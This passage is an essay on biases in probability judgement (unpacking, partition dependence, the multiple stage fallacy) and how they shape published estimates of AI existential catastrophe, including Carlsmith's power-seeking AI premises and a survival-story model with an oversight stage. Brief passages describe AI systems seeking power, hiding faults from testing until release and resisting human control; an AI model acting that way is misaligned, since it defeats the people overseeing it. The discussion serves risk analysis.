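Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested people who estimate probabilities as part of their work, and so have more reason to be careful than students guessing at causes of death. When someone goes missing in the wilderness, planners divide the search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each one. They also estimate the probability that the person is in "the rest of the world", meaning anywhere outside the area. Hill recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference, all trained in this method. On average, they had helped plan about 26 searches.

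Each planner looked at a map and heard about an invented case, a 27-year-old deer hunter missing in a Nova Scotia forest. The map showed a search area of 29 square kilometres, mostly enclosed by water, with a few places where the hunter could have got out. The planners first gave a probability that the hunter was inside the area and a probability that he was outside. Then half of them estimated the probability that he was in each of five segments of the area, while the others estimated the probability that he had left it in each of five ways. Finally, everyone answered the first two questions again.

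| | Planners who judged five segments inside | Planners who judged five ways out |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate for the whole | 82% | 19% |
| Sum of the five parts | 107% | 72% |

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total probability than they had first given the whole. The average total of 107% for the segments is impossible, because a hunter cannot be in two segments at once. The total of 72% for the ways out is possible, but it is nearly four times the 19% those planners had given a few minutes earlier.

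When Hill then asked again about the whole, the planners who had considered the five ways out did not adopt the higher figure. Their average rose only from 19% to 22%, while the other group's fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men had raised their estimate for the hypothesis they unpacked. Eight of those 11 came from the more experienced half of the sample, so experience did not prevent the increase, although with so few people the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

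In a real search, it matters a lot which figure the planners start with. Suppose a team searches the whole area, with a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and finds nothing. A planner who began with a 19% probability that he was outside the area should raise it to about 44%, while one who began with 72% should raise it to about 90%. Hill suspects that planners often keep searching the original area for too long because they have divided it into segments but treated everywhere outside it as a single category. Leaving the area too soon is also risky, because the first searchers to pass a lost person often miss them.

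Political experts also judge a scenario more probable after thinking it through. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, including some in which Quebec left Canada and some in which it stayed. The specialists gave higher probabilities to scenarios that excluded one another, so their probabilities added up to more than 100%.

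The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and easily imagine other outcomes. That ability is useful, but it also gives them more scenarios to overrate. His hedgehogs, who explain most events by one big idea, were more likely to dismiss scenarios that did not fit it. Foxes had the better forecasting record in the rest of Tetlock's research, so good forecasters are susceptible to the effect too.

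Tetlock found much the same when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They judged how likely the crisis had been, at different points, to end in something worse than the peaceful settlement that followed. Experts who considered the worse endings in separate groups, such as local fighting and fighting that spread, gave them a higher total probability than experts who judged them all at once. Of all these experiments, this is probably the closest to a question about AI catastrophe, because people must imagine a disaster that has never happened in order to judge it.

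### Drifting towards equal shares

Support theory concerns what a description brings to mind, but the number of cases a question lists can also affect people's answers, even when the extra cases add nothing new. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal share for each case listed, an effect called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every case the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

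The forecasters discussed earlier deliberately argued for equal shares, using the principle of indifference. The wording of a question can also lead people to equal shares without any such argument, even when it contains no list. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses a question about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. One wording leads people to think of two cases, "hotter" and "not hotter", which suggests a probability of one half. Another leads them to compare Sunday with each of the other six days, which suggests one seventh.

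A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a stated probability as a mixture of a person's support for an event and a prior belief that favours no case over another. Suppose the mixture is 30% equal shares and 70% real belief:

stated probability = 0.3 × (number of catastrophe cases ÷ number of all cases) + 0.7 × real belief.

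Someone who really believes that catastrophe has a probability of 2% would then answer as follows.

| Cases in the question | Equal share for catastrophe | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe, four kinds of good outcome | 20% | 7% |
| One catastrophe, one good outcome | 50% | 16% |
| Four kinds of catastrophe, one good outcome | 80% | 25% |

The first and last rows are both legitimate partitions into five items, and a researcher could choose either without meaning to influence anyone. Switching from the first to the last adds 18 percentage points to the stated probability whatever the person believes, but the relative increase is much larger for someone who thinks the risk is small. If someone believes the risk is 50%, their stated probability would rise from 41% to 59%, an increase of less than half. If they believe it is 2%, their stated probability would more than triple.

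The 30% is invented, and no fixed weight can be right for everyone. A 30% weight would make 15% the lowest possible answer to a yes-or-no question, and plenty of people give AI extinction less than 1%. People with firm opinions presumably put far less weight on equal shares. But most people asked about AI catastrophe have no firm opinion, and even specialists have little direct evidence. The number of cases therefore probably matters on this subject, for instance in a Delphi study (a survey in several rounds) that offers experts five levels of severity.

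Letting people answer with a range does not remove the bias. In two studies reported in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave a lower and an upper probability, which let them show that they didn't know, but their ranges still depended on how the possibilities were divided.

### Lists that lower the estimate

So far, adding detail has raised the probability people give, but it can also lower it. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets, a second that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third that she hated "horses or some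 other types of pets".

All three questions describe the same event, because a child who hates any type of pet fits all of them. But averaged over several such descriptions, people's answers were 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example like tarantulas, and 44.6% with an atypical one like horses. Judgements of this last kind are called superadditive, because people give the whole event a higher probability when no examples are listed. The original form of support theory rules this out, since it holds that unpacking A can never reduce s(A).

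The proposed explanation is that people think of only part of the category in either case. When asked about hated pets, they already think of spiders and snakes, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing. When asked about horses or other pets, they think mainly of horses instead of the pets they would otherwise have thought of, and few happy eight-year-olds hate horses.

Two further groups memorised a list of words that included the examples, then answered the plain question. Their averages were 55.1% and 55.0%, about the same as with no examples at all. Having horses in mind did not lower the estimate, so the example had to be part of the question to lower it.

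Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that listing typical examples had no effect on people's estimates, while listing atypical ones lowered them. In one question, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". An atypical example can raise the estimate if it seems more probable than the cases it displaces.

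The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, ran four experiments with a total of 1,115 people. They asked some people, for example, how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Others saw Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the list was more varied. In the first experiment, a small pilot, the average probability with no examples fell between those for the two kinds of list. The researchers suspected that three cities in eastern Europe keep people's minds on eastern Europe, while cities in different regions remind them of the rest of the continent.

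Separating two procedures makes these results easier to reconcile with the earlier ones. In one, a person reads a list and gives a single probability for everything on it. The list may raise that probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that one earlier paper by proponents of support theory had predicted an increase three times and found it only twice. In the other procedure, a person gives each item its own probability and somebody adds them up. The total is usually larger than the probability given for the whole, often by a wide margin. Hill's planners did both within minutes, and the sum of the parts went up by 53 percentage points while their revised estimate for the whole went up by 3.

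Even separate estimates do not always add up to more than 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how probable it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and asked others how probable it was that petrol freezes at the lower temperature. The average answers added up to less than 100%. Perhaps people who know little about either liquid see little support for the statement they are given and do not consider that the opposite statement has just as little. That could also happen with obscure claims about AI.

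The effect of listing AI scenarios on a single overall estimate is hard to predict. A person asked whether AI will kill everyone may first think of a rogue superintelligence. If the question mentions birth rates collapsing because people prefer AI companions, the person may mainly judge that scenario, find it far-fetched, and give a lower estimate. A sceptic could lower the estimate by mentioning only odd scenarios, and a worried person could raise it by choosing vivid and varied ones.

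### Bias or a cure for forgetting?

Someone who gives a catastrophe a 5% probability as a whole, and then gives its disjoint scenarios probabilities that add up to 11%, has made at least one mistake. Listing the scenarios might have made the 11% too high, or the 5% might be too low because the person forgot some of the scenarios.

People certainly forget some possibilities when they estimate a probability. Rottenstreich and Tversky asked one group how likely it was that a criminal trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another how likely it was to end in either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. The second group gave a higher probability. A hung jury is easy to overlook, so in this case the list probably corrected an error. Fault trees are meant to correct the same kind of omission. An engineer who has never considered a loose cable should think the failure more likely after seeing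 it in the diagram.

Official statistics make it possible to check which answers in the study of causes of death were closer to the truth. Tversky and Koehler's students also gave estimates for unnatural causes, either as a whole or split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

| | Judged as a whole | Sum of three parts | Actual share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | 92% |
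| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. In both cases, the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole, so no one could tell from the students' answers alone which estimate unpacking had improved.

The one exception is when the parts exclude one another and add up to more than 100%, as the segments in Hill's search area did. Their total is then certainly too high. AI estimates will often add up to well under 100%. A sum of 11% is possible, and so is 5%, and the true risk could also be higher or lower than both.

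Hill says the shift among the more experienced planners is hard to interpret without some measure of whether their judgements had improved, and he suggests studying calibration. His hunter was invented, so there was no true location to score the answers against. In real searches, somebody usually finds the person, so researchers could compare planners' estimates with the results.

Tetlock could compare forecasts with outcomes for some of his scenarios, and working through them did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate. Quebec, for example, did not secede, so any increase in the probability experts gave to secession made their forecasts less accurate. This is evidence against unpacking as a general way to improve forecasts. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of Tetlock's questions asked whether the status quo would change within a few years, and it usually doesn't over such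 periods. People disagree about AI partly because they disagree about whether the coming decades will resemble those years.

A stronger objection to adding up scenarios is that the unpacking is usually one-sided. Someone who works on AI risk may have spent years describing ways AI could go wrong, and then compare all of them with a single alternative, "things go fine". According to support theory, this comparison inflates the estimated risk even if every scenario is reasonable. Unpacking both sides removes the most obvious bias, as in the invented example where the estimate came back to about 6%. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because some scenarios on either side may seem more likely only because they are vivid. Asking forecasters for both the overall probability and the probability of each scenario at least exposes the conflict between them.

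No published experiment seems to have tested unpacking on AI catastrophe itself, by giving one randomly chosen group a single question and another group a list of scenarios. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, preferably with a third group who saw good and bad outcomes in equal detail. We would then know how much of the difference between published estimates might come from how people describe the possibilities.

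## Why does multiplying the steps of a scenario often give a low number?

Adding up separately estimated scenarios usually gives a high total, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single scenario tends to give a low number, because every step below 100% makes the product smaller. Six steps that each seem 50% likely give less than 2%, and six that each seem 80% likely give 26%. The outcome may really be that improbable, or the forecaster may have underestimated the steps, and you can't tell which from the product alone.

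### Carlsmith's six premises

Many AI estimates of this kind copy or oppose the calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). The paper estimates how likely it is that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so permanent disempowerment can count even if nobody dies.

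The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
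|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
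| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on his colleagues' research. He invites readers to substitute their own figure. He puts the chance of strong incentives at 80% because planning and awareness seem useful for so many jobs. The remaining 20% covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

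He is less sure that safe systems will be much harder to build. He thinks it looks very difficult to make a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but the system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets. Testing should expose many faults, and a system can hide them only if it cares about being released and nobody catches it. But a company might release a system it doesn't fully understand because the system is profitable or competitors are catching up.

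A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks smaller accidents would probably come first, so damage on this scale would require people to have responded badly to them. He still gives this premise 65%, since some developers will be careless and others will feel pressure to keep up. The loss of all human power is a much bigger step. Governments could ban some systems and companies could recall others, although by that stage he thinks "things are looking dire". He says he has thought least about the last premise, which would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

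Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not say in the report which premises had become more probable.

Later writers mostly kept Carlsmith's structure. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, searched two forums for step-by-step models with probabilities and found eleven, which were Carlsmith's own and ten reviews that put different numbers into his steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also maps its claims onto his premises. Progress since 2021 makes his probabilities for feasibility and incentives look too low. Setting both to 100% and leaving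 the rest unchanged nearly doubles the result, to 9.9%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave each a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. Trump had passed four of the stages by the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. On Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%.

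Trump went on to win, but that alone is weak evidence against Silver's estimate, because events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that anyone who had seen Trump pass four stages should have given him much better odds in the remaining two. Yudkowsky finds three faults in estimates like Silver's, and Carlsmith warns readers about much the same three in his own estimate.

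One mistake is updating too little after assuming that the earlier steps happened. Forecasters can imagine Trump winning four stages and still picture him as a weak candidate, even though a weak candidate would probably have lost one of them. To see how this could affect Carlsmith's estimate, suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the probabilities of the three middle premises depend on which it is. These figures are invented so that the averages match his.

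| Premise | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 70% | 10% | 40% |

A forecaster who multiplies the averages gets Carlsmith's 5.1% for the whole chain. But if safe systems prove much harder to build, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 87.5%, which makes the later steps more probable too. The correct conditional probabilities are then 80% for the damage and 66% for the loss of power, and the chain gives 10.4%. Carlsmith knew he had to adjust for this. He writes that assuming the earlier premises makes the damage much more likely, and his 65% is supposed to include that, but we can't tell from the number alone whether he adjusted enough.

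Another fault is treating optional steps as required. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or people might cause a disaster even though alignment is easy. Carlsmith accepts both possibilities, so he calls his product a lower bound. His own figures give some idea of how much is missing:

- In 13% of futures, APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak. If somebody builds them anyway in a quarter of those futures, and the later steps keep their probabilities, the total rises by 0.3 percentage points.
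- In 31% of futures, APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong, but safe systems are not much harder to build. If 5% of those futures end in catastrophe anyway, the total rises by 1.6 points.

The sum is close to the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add. The missing routes matter most where he thinks a premise is probably false, because the chain excludes the most futures there.

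The remaining fault is that forecasters avoid probabilities near 100%, which makes a long list of steps give a lower answer than a short one. Suppose a forecaster adds six more premises to Carlsmith's chain, each with a true probability of 99%. The product should fall only from 5.1% to 4.8%. If the forecaster thinks 99% sounds overconfident and writes 90% each time, it falls to 2.7%. Yudkowsky points out that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to keep adding stages.

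This can't explain most of Carlsmith's result, however. If he had given 100% to feasibility, incentives and the final premise, the product would still be only 10.4%. The two 40% figures lower the product most, and he gives reasons for thinking that those steps will probably not happen, so he didn't choose 40% out of reluctance to say 95%.

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares 2021) shows how much two people's estimates can differ when they use the same steps. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of his argument with three premises: APS systems are feasible, safe ones are much harder to build, and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives these 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and suspects that even this is too low because of the multiple stage fallacy. But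 a reluctance to sound confident can't by itself explain the gap between 20% and 95% on the last premise. As Soares acknowledges, he and Carlsmith also disagree about what powerful AI could do and how well people could respond.

### Multiplication itself is sound

The chain rule, the theorem for multiplying conditional probabilities, holds for any number of steps. If every conditional probability is right and the outcome requires every step, the product is exactly right, however small it is. The name "multiple stage fallacy" suggests that multiplying is the mistake, but only the inputs can be wrong, either the probabilities or the claim that all the steps are necessary. A critic therefore has to say which input is wrong and why, not just that there are many stages.

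Readers of Yudkowsky's post made a similar complaint. One thought the name blurred the difference between analysing an event in stages and making the mistakes he describes. Another quoted someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting research project, and recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. This is one person's recollection, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

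Carlsmith also notes that the alternatives have problems. A forecaster who judges the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen first. Finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives some idea of how much multiplying the steps changes an estimate. In it, 42 people interested in AI risk estimated the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, assuming someone builds AGI. They also gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's.

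| | Asked directly | Product of the average steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Multiplying lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. This effect is small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. But the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to make their answers agree, so the effect would probably be larger with two separate groups.

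### The same error in reverse

Multiplying can also give a number that is too high. Suppose there are fifty independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go as low as 1% might give each of them 5%, which raises the combined estimate to 92% even though each individual estimate is only four percentage points too high.

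This looks like the opposite of the multiple stage fallacy, but a rule of logic named after Augustus De Morgan shows that it is the same error:

not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C).

Humanity survives the fifty dangers only if it avoids all of them. The forecaster who gave each danger a 5% chance instead of 1% also gave each escape a 95% chance instead of 99%. Multiplying those fifty underestimates together is the multiple stage fallacy applied to survival.

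Carlsmith's catastrophe scenario doesn't happen if any one of his premises is false. His appendix restates the argument as six ways for things to turn out fine. Their probabilities are 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Each figure is 100% minus the corresponding one in his original list, so the forecast is the same. Lowering the probability of a step towards catastrophe from 80% to 70% raises the probability of the corresponding way out from 20% to 30%.

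The effect of a forecaster's timidity depends on which outcome they break into steps. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can give a six-step path to catastrophe at most 53%. If the same person instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, as Soares does at greater length in his disjunctive argument, they can give survival at most 53%, which puts catastrophe at 47% or more.

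*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests asking whether people will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of asking, as Carlsmith does, whether they will avoid one. The reviewer worries that Carlsmith's framing systematically lowers estimates. The two framings are equally correct mathematically, so a careful forecaster could try both and compare the answers. Carlsmith's answers match, but this is weak reassurance because he deliberately made them consistent and admits he had got used to thinking in terms of his report's six premises.

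### From eleven claims to one number

Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates, has a list of eleven claims he calls the Doom Train. He thinks anyone who doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity must accept at least one of them. Robins put probabilities on the claims after debating Shapira, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), and did so again fourteen months later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

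| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Development is safe, and progress slow enough to manage (two claims, judged together) | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| People can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
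| Once they do, we will enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| Believing in AI doom is bad reasoning | no figure | no figure |

Robins did not simply multiply the chances that the claims are false. His 2026 total has two routes to doom. In one, AGI arrives, its goals are bad, and nobody stops it:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.99 ≈ 32.9%.

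In the other, the AI is well-behaved, unambitious or successfully aligned (49% if AGI arrives), but things go badly all the same:

0.95 × 0.49 × 0.20 ≈ 9.3%.

Together they give 42.2%. Robins would have got only 6.6%, a drop of more than four-fifths, by treating one optional step as required and multiplying all the claims in a single chain. Doom would then have required both an unaligned AI and a failure to enjoy peace after solving alignment.

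The published figures are much lower than 42% because Robins adjusted them afterwards. In 2025 the claims gave 30.63%, and he multiplied this by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because most superforecasters (people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts) expected no catastrophe, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. The result was 2.76%. Even if the eleven claims had given 100%, these multipliers would have reduced it to 9%, so the claims had little influence on the final number. Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Applying them to the odds gives 3.8%.

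Within two weeks Robins had revised the post, and Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* lists it under a new title with the figure 3.38%. By then his estimate from the claims, before adjustment, was about 37.5%. In 2026 Robins called the old multipliers a mistake. He dropped two of them and took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' 0.88% and 40% on his own 42.22%, which gives 17.42%. His estimate from the claims had risen by less than five percentage points, so nearly all of the rise in his final figure came from the new way of adjusting. Robins admits that the weight is arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%.

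A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% without any such adjustment, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger sees five things that could prevent a catastrophe. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, a 60% chance that people shut AI down after some near misses, and a 20% chance that AI could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is

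0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks this estimate has all three of Yudkowsky's faults. He is most convincing about the missing routes. One rogue AI might do enormous damage even if nearly all the others are safe, or people might gradually lose power without any AI attacking them. (The blogger estimates deliberate misuse and similar dangers separately, at about 8%.)

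The blogger replies that the probabilities are explicitly conditional, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. But a forecaster can state that a probability is conditional and still update it too little. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, alignment is probably harder than the blogger thought, so better methods are also less likely to work. Lowering the chance that they work from 70% to 40% doubles the result to 5.2%.

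The blogger also defends taking "the outside view on each step", which means allowing for general uncertainty at every stage. Harms calls this nonsense. In his parody, humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, 99% feels like a reasonable outside view for each year, and the chance of catastrophe comes out at 63%. Harms has a point, because a general doubt about the whole argument should count only once. If that doubt lowers each of five steps by a tenth, it lowers the product by 41%. Carlsmith risked a similar error when he tried to include his general doubts about the argument in the probabilities of his premises.

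### A typical product and an average one

All these calculations use a single number for each step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses the whole spread of its survey answers instead, with a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers and repeats this 5,000 times.

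About half of the products were below 3%, but around 5% were 50% or more. The geometric mean of all the products (the nth root of n numbers multiplied together) was about 1.6%, while the ordinary average was around 15%.

Multiplying the steps often gives a low number because a high probability for one step cannot make up for a low probability for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a step that is certain leaves the product at 1.3%. A product is large only when every step has a high probability, so most products are small and a few large ones raise the average.

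This is correct, but it doesn't make 1.6% the probability of catastrophe. If an unseen coin toss had decided whether our world has a 0.1% or a 40% risk, the geometric mean of the two risks would be 2%, but the probability of catastrophe would be about 20%. Anyone who sold insurance at 2% would expect to lose a lot of money. The essay's author concedes that people could dispute 1.6% as fair betting odds, and puts more weight on the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world. But that claim also treats disagreements among 42 people as a range of possible worlds. The advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is good whichever average one prefers.

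The author also admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The computer can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about controlling AI, although people who are pessimistic about one are often pessimistic about the other. In an invented example with two steps, half the respondents give 10% to both steps and half give 90% to both.

| How the computer picks answers | Equally likely products | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
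|---|---|---|---|
| Each step from a random person | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |
| Both steps from the same person | 1%, 81% | 41% | 9% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the average from 25% to 41%. The geometric mean stays at 9%, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and correlation doesn't change the average of a sum. The essay's 1.6% would therefore not change, but its average of about 15% is too low if people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others.

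## Can the risk be given as a range instead of one number?

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a story where AI causes a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask how humanity might survive. They want sceptics to share the burden of proof. Sceptics who dismiss every story of destruction as speculative may find that the survival stories are speculative too.

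They look a few thousand years ahead. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They count a world governed by AI systems as survival if people keep a good deal of personal freedom.

### Four ways to survive

1. **Technical plateau**: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
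2. **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
3. **Alignment**: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight**: extremely powerful AI with destructive goals exists, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

Any one of these is enough, whereas on Soares's list everything had to go right. Cappelen and colleagues judge each story on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity tosses the second. Only four tails in a row mean destruction, so

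P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄),

where each s is the chance that a story comes true after the earlier ones have failed. Judging the stories in order also avoids counting the same survival twice. A castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue should ask how likely the second is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

The paper works out the result for five imaginary forecasters.

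| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the probability that the pessimist gives it, and their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the overall chance of survival. That chance is 99.99% for the optimist and 34.39% for the pessimist, a factor of only about 2.9.

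The factor of 6,561 arises because the two forecasters' chances of failure are 10% and 90% at each of the four stages, and 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561. A ninefold difference in the survival probabilities doesn't always have such a large effect. If the optimist gave each story a 45% chance of working and the pessimist gave it 5%, their probabilities of destruction would be 9.2% and 81.5%, which differ only by a factor of about nine. The gap is enormous when one forecaster is nearly sure that each story will work.

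Cappelen and colleagues think nobody should be that sure. A lasting technical plateau is doubtful because money and talent are going into AI. A ban needs agreement among rivals who would each gain by continuing to develop it. Powerful AI systems would compete with people for resources and might resist human control. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, long enough for even a tiny yearly risk to add up.

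They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, because 20% × 25% = 5%.

Whether 75% is too confident depends on the arguments about each story. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the case against alignment is weak. Nation states have long-term goals and often come into conflict, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. A father needs some money and power to look after his children, but he needn't want ever more of either. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the risk would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never meant to rule alignment out. They also point out that states deter one another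 partly because they are similarly strong. Humans may have no way to deter a far more powerful AI.

### Stories missing from the list

A forecaster who can't settle on one figure for each story can give a range. If each story has a chance of between 5% and 25%, the probability of destruction is between 32% and 81%. (The paper prints 24% instead of 32%, but 24% is the result for five stories at 25%.) The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* already lets its experts give a range that they think would contain their probability if they took more time to specify it.

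Such a range allows for doubt about the listed stories, but the list itself may be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung raises this problem in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025). In his example, people have lost control of many superhuman AI systems, some with goals that conflict with ours. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would meet resistance from the others. Similarly, humans may have survived one another because no single person has had the power to kill everyone.

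That future doesn't fit any of the four stories well. Cappelen and colleagues classed it as a special case of oversight, although the people in it don't oversee anything. Dung's main concern is whether forecasters thought of it when they chose a probability for oversight. If the moderate optimist had thought of it, they might have said 70% instead of 50%, and the risk would have been 3.75%.

A forecaster can correct the estimate by adding a residual fifth story, "humanity survives in some other way", but still needs a probability for it. If q is the probability that this story comes true after the other four have failed, the corrected risk is the old risk multiplied by (1 − q). A q of 20% lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, and a q of 80% lowers it to 1.25%. Dung argues that nobody can estimate q without some idea of what the residual contains.

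Dung's claim is a little too strong as a general rule, but it holds for AI. A fire insurer can estimate how many fires will have causes missing from its list, because it knows how many did in the past. Forecasters have no such record for AI.

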